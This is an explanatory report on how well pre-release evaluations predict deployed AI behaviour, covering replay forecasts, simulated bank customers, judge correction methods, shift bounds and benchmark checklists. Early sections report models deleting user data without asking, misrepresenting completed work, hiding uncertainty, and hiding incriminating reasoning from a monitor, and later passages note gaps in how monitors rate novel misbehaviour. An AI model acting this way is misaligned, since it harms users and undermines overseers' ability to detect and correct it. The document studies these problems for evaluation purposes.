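A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated continuations of each session to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge, and a plausible tool response can still be wrong. For Sol, a newer model served as the judge and chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

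OpenAI has published one rough check of a forecast for agents. Its simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of Sol's internal use found increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, so the simulation already included some use of the new model. OpenAI also warns that its employees' work differs from that of its customers.

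OpenAI reported in a September system card that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also reported in the card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for such simulations has relied on that reasoning, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, in which case the drop in flags overstates the improvement.

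### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for letting the collectors publish their chats. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement on chance.

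Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For six behaviours linked to tool use and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, forecasts from the old conversations had errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so they give a model few chances to show these six behaviours.

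An outside auditor also can't read a model's private reasoning. In the main study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

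Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. The 11 models that also had results from Anthropic's Petri ranked almost identically under both methods (a rank correlation of 0.97). They warn that the judge might be biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The rankings may also agree only because both methods detect common faults, such as made-up facts, so the agreement may be weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

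### Simulated customers at a bank

A company without a suitable store of conversations can simulate the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank whose chat agents serve customers in Brazil, does this before trying a new agent on real people. A language model writes the customer's messages, responding to each of the agent's replies, while simulated tools stand in for the bank's systems. This produces whole conversations, whereas OpenAI's method produces only one reply, but the customer's messages don't come from real use.

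Real customers wrote at most 50 words in 89.0% of conversations, while simulated customers did so in 22.4%. Like the simulated users in the τ-bench comparison, the simulated customers probably gave the agent more information than real people do. Nubank's experts correctly identified 77 of 100 transcripts as real or simulated.

To see whether the scores were still useful, Alcobaça and colleagues simulated four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already deployed. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. Its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. With only four versions, this is weak evidence, because a random ordering would get at most one pair wrong one time in six. The simulation also overstated the worst version's failure score, which was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. A simpler simulator,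 made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version as the worst.

Nubank uses the simulation only to choose what to test on customers. In one case it compared five versions of a new card-management agent and picked the one that least often handed customers to a human unnecessarily. In a randomized live trial, the share of sessions that ended without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent. Customers were also much more willing to recommend the service. The trial shows that the new agent was better than the old one, but not that the simulation had picked the best of the five, because the other four were not in the trial.

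Nubank then screened 29 configurations of low-cost open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In those simulations, the configuration it chose had a 35.2% failure rate at retrieving information, compared with 2.4% for the existing agent. Nubank improved the configuration's prompt before the live trial, where self-service rose by 8.8 points and customer satisfaction did not change significantly. If Nubank had decided on the simulated score alone, it might have rejected a better agent.

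Live trials can also reveal problems that the simulation can't. Nubank's simulated tools return a suitable answer without touching the real systems, so slow responses, software faults and unintended account changes don't appear.

### Rare failures, new features and graders

OpenAI's audit for new misbehaviour has a short record. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and they tested only that one fairly common behaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Assuming that their auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times, the researchers ruled out new misbehaviour that occurs in more than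 2.9 of every 100,000 replies.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Forecasting such failures requires oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, or extrapolating from near misses. Neither method helps if the failure depends on a feature that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations. For example, if a new version of ChatGPT adds the ability to make payments, last month's logs won't contain any, so the forecast will miss payment errors.

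Another limit is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. False alarms matter most for rare behaviour. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would give a rate of 10 per 100,000 for a model that never misbehaved, which is higher than GPT-5.4's measured rate for five of the 20 behaviours.

Unfamiliar misbehaviour is harder still to grade. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI tested it by removing one known category of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions. The monitor still gave a rating of 2 or higher to 95% of the cases it would normally rate 3, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss many serious failures of a new kind.

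Finally, OpenAI tested its own models on its own private data, with categories and graders it had chosen. Registering the forecasts publicly made them harder to adjust later, and the researchers disclosed their corrections. One correction raised the registered rate of false facts for GPT-5.2 from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, which changed the simulation's average score from slightly better than that of the old rates to slightly worse. Outsiders would have had trouble catching the error because recalculating the rate required access to the logs.

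## Correcting scores for a missing factor

The right correction depends on what evaluators know about the missing factor. If they can test every condition and know how common each one is in real use, they can calculate a corrected score. With less information, they may be able to correct part of the error, work out how large it could be, or make a narrower claim.

### Reweighting known conditions

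*Reweighting* estimates the target quantity by testing a model in every condition and weighting the results by each condition's share of real use. For example, Model 1 fails in 2% of short sessions and 6% of long ones, and Model 2 fails in 1% and 10%, so their overall failure rates depend on the share of sessions that are long.

Choosing between the models may not require the exact share. Model 2 leads by 1 point in short sessions and model 1 leads by 4 points in long ones, so the two fail equally often at

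break-even share = short-session lead / (short-session lead + long-session lead) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

A company that knows only that 30% to 50% of its sessions are long can safely choose model 1, which is better by 0.5 to 1.5 points across that range. If the estimate is 10% to 30%, either model could be better, but the worse one would trail by at most half a point.

Approving a model requires a more precise estimate of the share of long sessions than choosing between models does. The hospital that accepts failure rates up to 3% could approve model 1 only if at most 25% of its sessions are long, and model 2 only if at most 22% are. An estimate of 20% to 30% would be too imprecise to decide whether to approve either model.

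To correct for several missing factors, evaluators need to know how often the conditions occur together. If 40% of sessions are long and 30% are in Chinese, between 0% and 30% could be both. Suppose long Chinese sessions fail 20 points more often than the separate effects of length and language predict. The corrected failure rate could vary by 6 points depending on the overlap. Usage logs usually contain this information, but a survey that asks about length and language separately does not.

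### The price of more conditions

Each added condition uses part of the testing budget. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 short and 1,000 long sessions with each model and observes the failure rates above. Weighting long sessions at 40% gives model 1 a 1-point lead, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1, so the lead is not quite statistically significant. Running four times as many sessions narrows the interval to 0.4 to 1.6.

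If the evaluator had spent the original budget on short sessions alone, model 2 would have led by a statistically significant 1 point (interval 0.2 to 1.8), but that ranking would have been wrong for this customer.

Reweighting an existing test can also waste much of its data. If 5% of the test sessions are long, compared with 40% in real use, each long session has to count eight times. For outcomes that vary about equally in both conditions, the effective number of sessions is roughly

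effective sessions = actual sessions / Σ [deployment share(z)² / test share(z)]

The sum here is 3.6, so 1,000 sessions provide about as much information as 280 drawn from the right mix.

Each added factor leaves fewer sessions per combination of conditions. Spreading 1,000 sessions over the 32 combinations of five two-way factors leaves about 31 in each, and a combination with a 3% failure rate would show no failures 39% of the time. Evaluators can combine conditions that seem to behave alike, but they may then miss an interaction. A condition that accounts for 2% of use and adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate raises the overall rate by only 0.2 points, so it makes sense to start with conditions that could change the decision.

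Reweighted scores are also harder to compare. If 40% of sessions with model 1 are long and 10% of sessions with model 2 are, the developers will correctly report failure rates of 3.6% and 1.9%. A customer with 30% long sessions would choose model 2 based on those figures, even though model 1 would fail less often for them. Developers can avoid this by publishing the failure rate for each condition, so that customers can weight the rates by their own mix of sessions.

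### Correcting cheap scores with a few reliable labels

A company may have thousands of real sessions but only enough experts to check a few. A language model can judge all of them cheaply, though it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Applied to failure rates, their method estimates the judge's average error from the sessions that experts have also labelled, then subtracts it:

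corrected rate = judge's rate on all sessions − average of (judge's label − expert's label)

Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The method produces valid confidence intervals whatever the judge's accuracy, and a more accurate judge makes them narrower. But it treats the experts' labels as correct, so it can't remove an error that the experts share.

Suppose a judge flags 6.0% of 100,000 sessions, and experts and the judge both label a separate random sample of 1,000:

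| | Experts find a failure | Experts find no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags a failure | 35 | 30 |
| Judge flags nothing | 5 | 930 |

In this sample, the judge flags 6.5% of sessions as failures and the experts flag 4.0%, so the judge overstates the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 6.0% rate for all sessions gives a corrected rate of 3.5%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate, which in plainer notation is

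variance = p(1 − p)/n + (share of disagreements − bias²)/m

Here p is the judge's rate on n unlabelled sessions, m is the number of labelled sessions and the bias is the judge's average error. In the example, the 100,000 judged sessions barely reduce the standard error, from 0.62 points with the experts' labels alone to 0.59, because the judge and experts disagree 35 times in a sample with only 40 failures. With 10 disagreements, the standard error would fall to about 0.32 points. Matching that with expert labels alone would take more than three times as many labels.

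A weak judge can make the estimate less precise. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers. For a model that wins half of its comparisons, using a judge with that accuracy and little overall bias would give the correction a variance of about 0.32 per label, compared with 0.25 for people's labels alone.

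One remedy is to give the judge less influence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version called PPI++, which multiplies every judge label by a number λ, where 0 ignores the judge and 1 gives the original method. In the example above, the best λ is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 0.46 points and gives a corrected rate of 3.7%. For GPT-5.2's comparisons, even the best λ would help only about as much as collecting 15% more human labels, assuming that people and the judge each choose the two sides equally often. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* instead trains a classifier to find the comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people.

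### When the labelled sample is unrepresentative

The correction works only if the judge's average error in the labelled sample matches its average error in the rest of the data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the two errors can differ because researchers build labelled sets to study how the judge errs, while the test data reflect realistic use.

Suppose the experts label a set in which half of the sessions are failures. The judge from the example misses 12.5% of failures and wrongly flags 3.1% of good sessions, so it flags 45.3% of this set and appears to understate the failure rate by 4.7 points. Adding 4.7 points to the judge's 6.0% estimate for real use gives 10.7%, which is about three times the rate found with the random sample and further from that rate than the uncorrected estimate.

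If the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets, the evaluator can use them directly:

true rate = (judge's rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 3.4%, whatever the share of failures in the labelled set.

The judge's error rates may also depend on the type of session. Suppose the judge overstates failures by 1 point in short sessions and 4 points in long ones. If 40% of sessions in real use are long, the right correction is 2.2 points. But if 90% of the labelled sessions are long, the estimated correction is 3.7 points, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 2.3% instead of 3.8%. This happens because the correction itself omits session length. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) addresses this by estimating the judge's error separately for each group of cases. In its experiments,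 this produced narrower confidence intervals than either the ordinary correction or human labels alone.

Companies tend to label the sessions that users complain about or that a monitor flags. If every session has a known, non-zero chance of selection, evaluators can compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of session they rarely select. They can't do this for complaints, because nobody knows how likely each user was to complain. A small random sample is the simplest safeguard. It also suits most existing methods, which, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, assume that earlier results don't influence the choice of what to label.

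Labels from production arrive only after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the true outcomes may come late or never, while users and data keep changing. It argues for continuous monitoring, which would mean repeating the correction too. Before release, a developer can have experts label some replies from a deployment simulation.

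### Bounding an unmeasured factor

Evaluators can't remove the effect of a factor nobody recorded, but they can calculate how large it might be under stated assumptions. Lin and colleagues developed a way to do this for language models.

The correction starts with texts from a test, where the results are known, and texts from deployment, where they are not. Software converts each text X into a list of numbers, h(X). A difference between the test and deployment that appears in h(X) is *observable* shift, and any other difference is *unobservable*. Unobservable shift includes differences in facts outside the text and in details that a human reader would notice but h(X) does not capture.

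An evaluator can adjust for observable shift as follows:

adjusted loss = test average of [weight × (actual loss − predicted loss)] + deployment average of predicted loss

The loss measures how bad a result is, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The weight is how many times as common a text's recorded features are in deployment as in the test. If every weight is 1, the adjustment is the prediction-powered method with predicted losses in place of the judge's labels. The adjustment gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right, but only if h(X) contains everything relevant.

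Lin and colleagues limit the error that remains when something is missing:

bias² ≤ ρ² × C_Y² × C_D² × σ² × ν²

For example, suppose 10% of test sessions and 40% of real sessions are long, nobody recorded session length, and the recorded features neither differ between test and real sessions nor help predict failures. Model 1 then fails in 2.4% of test sessions and 3.6% of real ones, a bias of 1.2 percentage points.

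| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Average squared error when predicting the loss from recorded information | 0.0234 |
| ν² | Average squared weight based on recorded information (1 if the recorded features have the same mix) | 1 |
| C_Y² | Share of the prediction error that the missing information would explain | 0.0061 |
| C_D² | Increase in the average squared weight if the missing information were included, relative to ν² | 1 |
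| ρ | Correlation between the changes that the missing information would make to the predictions and to the weights | 1 |

The square root of the product is 0.012, which matches the actual bias of 1.2 points. Session length explains only 0.6% of the variation in failures here, yet it raises the failure rate by half. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss a factor just because it explains little of the variation between sessions.

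Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation and then square it again in the bound. The algebra requires squaring the correlation only once, and squaring it twice would make the bound too small unless the correlation is 0 or 1.

The evaluator can estimate σ² and ν² from the data but has to assume the other three values. With ρ and C_D² set to 1, the worst-case failure rate is 3.9% if the missing factor explains at most 1% of the variation in failures, and 5.8% if it explains up to 5%. The test results fit both assumptions equally well.

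### Choosing the assumed strength

An evaluator can choose plausible values by hiding some of the information they have and measuring how much the predictions and weights change. Lin and colleagues did something similar by comparing simple features, such as counts of words in different categories, with richer ones from the language model MPNet. The evaluator can use the measured changes as a point of comparison, but the data cannot rule out that the unrecorded factor has a stronger effect.

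If some deployment results are available, the evaluator can instead raise the assumed strength of the omitted factors until the worst case matches the observed result. Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and two altered versions, one that kept the logic of each problem and one that changed it. The ordinary adjustment overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both altered versions, and by more when the logic had changed. The omitted factors also had to be much stronger to explain the results on that version.

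The choice of h(X) also mattered. Most of the older, simpler language tools used to adjust the scores detected almost no difference between the original problems and those with changed logic, so their ν² was close to 1. GPT-4.1's own features produced a much larger ν². A ν² near 1 can therefore mean either that the test matches deployment or that the evaluator's tools can't detect the difference.

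The researchers also used the bound to train models for the worst case. On Amazon reviews, they generated each label from ten known text features and hid a random selection of those features in each of 100 runs. The stronger the hidden features were, the more the method improved on the ordinary adjustment. In two other datasets the true strength was unknown, so they tried 11 values of the product ρ × C_Y × C_D:

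- **EmoBank:** the model rates how positive a sentence sounds, and the training and target sentences differ in how positive their writers meant them to be. The gain was largest at about 0.8.
- **Hate speech:** the model learns from comments on Reddit and then classifies comments on another site, Gab. The gain was largest at about 0.06.

Performance eventually got worse as the assumed factor got stronger. The best strength to assume differed 13-fold across datasets, so an evaluator can't safely borrow a value from another dataset. These were also training experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about which value would give an accurate limit on a benchmark score.

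A wide bound is enough for some decisions. If a company accepts failure rates up to 10%, a worst case of 5.8% is good enough, provided the company accepts the assumptions behind it. The same bound would be too wide to rank two models whose scores differ by one percentage point. The method assumes that every kind of deployed session had some chance of appearing in the test, so it can't account for a feature that the test never included.

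### Narrowing the claim

If evaluators can't justify a bound, they can still state which conditions a score covers. BenchmarkCards, the form that Raman and colleagues proposed for medical benchmarks, divides this work between two people. The benchmark's maker answers factual questions about the test once, and each buyer then compares the answers with their own planned use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* fills in a card for the Oxford trial of medical advice, which includes these entries:

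| Question | Benchmark | Patients using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | Patients write their own messages |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Patients may leave out or misreport details |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | The patient decides |
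| What outcome counts? | The model's correct answers | Whether patients use those answers |

The score is therefore evidence that the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of complete cases written by doctors, but not that patients who use the models will identify their own condition.

A buyer who needs the broader claim can test its assumptions in stages. The paper recommends starting with differences that show up in conversations, such as patients' wording, and fixing any that cause a large drop. Studies of what people do with the answers come later because they cost more. The paper argues that the early stage needs only a few samples, in response to the objection that this testing is too expensive.

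That is true for large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83%, an evaluator needs about 100 cases per condition. Detecting a rise in failures from 2.0% to 3.6% takes about 1,700 per condition. Finding no difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the assumption holds. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether the cards lead to better deployments.

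McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, built a broader checklist called BenchRisk. From the documentation of 26 benchmarks, they compiled 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 measures to reduce those risks. The risk from each problem is

risk = severity × likelihood

BenchRisk initially assigns every problem a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for measures that reduce the risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and converts each total to a score from 0 to 100.

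AILuminate, a safety benchmark, had the highest average, at 74. GPQA scored 43 and GSM8K 31. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had nothing in place to address a task definition too broad for their questions to cover. A benchmark's makers could fix that by narrowing the stated scope, without writing new questions.

BenchRisk's scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers scored BBQ separately, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At least one of BenchRisk's creators also worked on AILuminate, and the project plans to accept benchmark makers' own answers without evidence. BenchRisk doesn't estimate whether a benchmark's score is too high or too low. It is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

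Benchmarks get a higher longevity score from BenchRisk if their makers keep the test questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check or reweight the results. Benchmark makers could reduce this problem by publishing results for each condition while keeping the questions private.

### Deciding whether to measure more

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask whether a benchmark contains enough information to determine a particular decision. They call it *complete* for that decision if any two candidates with the same benchmark evidence require the same action:

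action = φ(evidence)

for some rule φ. This resembles the requirement that Prentice set for surrogate endpoints in medicine. Suppose a model 4 fails in 1% of short sessions, as model 2 does, but in only 5% of long ones. If 40% of sessions are long, model 4 fails 2.6% of the time and model 2 fails 4.6%. The hospital with a 3% limit should accept model 4 and reject model 2, yet they have identical results on the short-session test. No further analysis of those results can separate them, so the hospital needs new information.

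Mansouri and Arai looked for such conflicts in existing datasets, none of which involved language models. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, they used seven test results to predict another. They report that 97.9% of the groups of chemicals with the same seven results were mixed, meaning that their outcomes differed. But one exception is enough to make a large group mixed, and predicting the most common outcome in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of new chemicals. The share of mixed groups can therefore be much higher than the rate at which a benchmark leads to wrong decisions.

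The researchers also tested a cautious policy of relying on the benchmark's evidence only when all known cases with similar evidence had the same outcome, and measuring the missing property in every other case.

| Dataset | Wrong decisions using the benchmark alone | Wrong decisions under the cautious policy | Cases needing another measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 1.19% | 0.027% | 99.3% |
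| JARVIS (properties of materials) | 20.3% | 0.128% | 97.5% |

The policy was accurate mainly because it measured the missing property in nearly every case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost:

break-even cost of a measurement = (wrong decisions avoided / measurements made) × cost of a wrong decision

In JARVIS, another measurement is worth making if it costs less than 20.7% of what a wrong decision costs. In Tox21, the limit is 1.18%, because decisions based on the original evidence were already right most of the time.

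Adding a well-chosen measurement can decide many more cases than adding a routine one, with fewer wrong decisions. In a test with 187 JARVIS materials, one well-chosen measurement was enough to decide 72.0% of new cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54% of all cases. Adding a measurement similar to the original benchmark decided only 15.1%, with wrong decisions in 3.69%. The better measurement was unusually easy to choose, though, because it had a correlation of 0.98 with the property in question. AI developers will seldom have a measurement that tracks deployed behaviour so closely.

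The same reasoning applies to a single purchase. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance that testing long sessions would save it from a mistake costing $100,000, the test is worth up to $30,000.

### What the EU Code requires

Regulation limits how far a developer can rely on convenient test conditions. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, risk assessments should account for the system around a model, other software that may use it and the computing power available when it runs, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

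*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in the Code's Appendix 3.2. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. They must also match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the context in which they expect people to use the model. Suitable measures include changing the computing budget, scaffolding, tools and prompts. The requirement to match the expected context concerns external validity.

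The deployment shares used to reweight a score can go out of date, so it matters that developers keep reviewing how people use their models. Developers who sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and must monitor the model after release. They can run lighter evaluations at other times, and these need not meet the standards in Appendix 3. At least once a year, they review whether their safety framework still suits how people use their models and how they expect people to use them over the next 12 months.

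Following the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers over these models start on 2 August 2026. The Code says that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Evaluators can find more practical advice in RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which was published shortly before the final Code and collects practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has also produced a guide for outside evaluators that emphasizes elicitation.

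Under the Code, elicitation should match both potential misusers and the expected use, so a developer may need to report two scores, with the test conditions for each.
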